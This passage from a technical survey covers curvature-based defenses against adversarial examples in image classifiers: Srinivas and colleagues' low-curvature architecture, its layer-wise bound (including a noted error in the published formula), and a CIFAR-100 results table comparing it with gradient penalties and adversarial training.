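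*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm of the attack during training, without noise or a linearity penalty. The basic method takes 2% longer than ordinary single-step training. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, it reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best single-step methods in the same benchmark. GradAlign and ELLE-A reached 44% to 45% at 8/255 in their own papers, but with different training set-ups, so the difference may not come from the methods.

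### Curvature from layer to layer

All these penalties act only near the training images. Srinivas and colleagues instead limited curvature for every possible input by controlling each layer of the network. A network is a chain of functions, each applied to the output of the one before. For functions of one variable, differentiating the chain gives

|f″/f′| ≤ Σᵢ |fᵢ″/fᵢ′| · |f₁′| · … · |fᵢ₋₁′|,

where fᵢ is the i-th layer. The left side is normalized curvature in one dimension. Each layer contributes its own curvature, multiplied by the slopes of all the layers before it. If the first layer multiplies its input by 3 and the second has a normalized curvature of at most 2, the limit for the two together is 6.

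The published formula also includes the slope of layer i in that layer's own term, which must be a mistake. For a single layer with a curvature of 1 and a slope of 0.5, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.5, below the layer's actual curvature. The proof in the appendix stops at layer i − 1 until the final simplification adds the extra factor.

For layers with many inputs and outputs, the gradient's largest stretching factor replaces the slope, and each term also includes the layer's width. The resulting limit is very loose, but it shows what to reduce. Srinivas and colleagues changed three kinds of layer:

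- They replaced ReLU with centered softplus, log((1 + e^(βx))/2)/β. Its normalized curvature is at most β. It approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line x/2 as β approaches zero. Training adjusts β in each layer.
- They divided the weights of convolutional and fully connected layers by their largest stretching factor, so that these layers can't magnify a change.
- They limited the stretching factor of batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, to a trainable maximum M. Fixing it at 1 made training fail.

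The training objective adds one weighted sum of all the β values and another of all the log M values. Srinivas and colleagues did not penalize the bound itself, because the product of the stretching factors would grow exponentially with depth.

### What the architecture achieves

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. C is mean normalized curvature, and the last two columns give accuracy under PGD with ℓ2 budgets of 0.05 and 0.15.

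| Training | Time per epoch | C | Clean | 0.05 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 s | 271 | 77.4% | 60.0% | 23.4% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 100 s | 70 | 77.4% | 60.9% | 23.9% |
| Low-curvature architecture | 160 s | 70 | 77.3% | 61.2% | 25.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 270 s | 89 | 77.2% | 71.9% | 49.2% |
| Architecture and gradient penalty | 350 s | 25 | 77.3% | 72.7% | 53.0% |
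| Adversarial training | 500 s | 64 | 77.0% | 72.8% | 54.8% |

The comparison with CURE showed that the architecture alone reduced curvature but barely improved robustness. Ordinary softplus with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) is simpler and reduced C just as much without extra computation. The low-curvature network was nearly as robust as the adversarially trained one only when the gradient penalty was added.

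That comparison covers only small perturbations. The adversarial training used an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, far below the perturbation lengths of up to 1.7 in the CIFAR-10 tests. It lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the low-curvature architecture could avoid only a small loss. The table includes adversarial training as a separate baseline on the ordinary architecture, so it doesn't show how robust a low-curvature network would be if it also trained on adversarial examples.

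The clearest benefit was more stable gradients. Under small random noise, the gradients of the low-curvature networks changed about a tenth as much as those of standard networks. This should make DeepFool's steps more accurate, although Srinivas and colleagues were mainly interested in explanations of a network's predictions, which often rely on gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* has the same purpose but does not explicitly penalize input curvature. It relies instead on ordinary training to limit the loss's curvature with respect to the weights, which it links to curvature with respect to the input. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) continues the work on activation functions and also measures the loss's curvature with respect to the weights.
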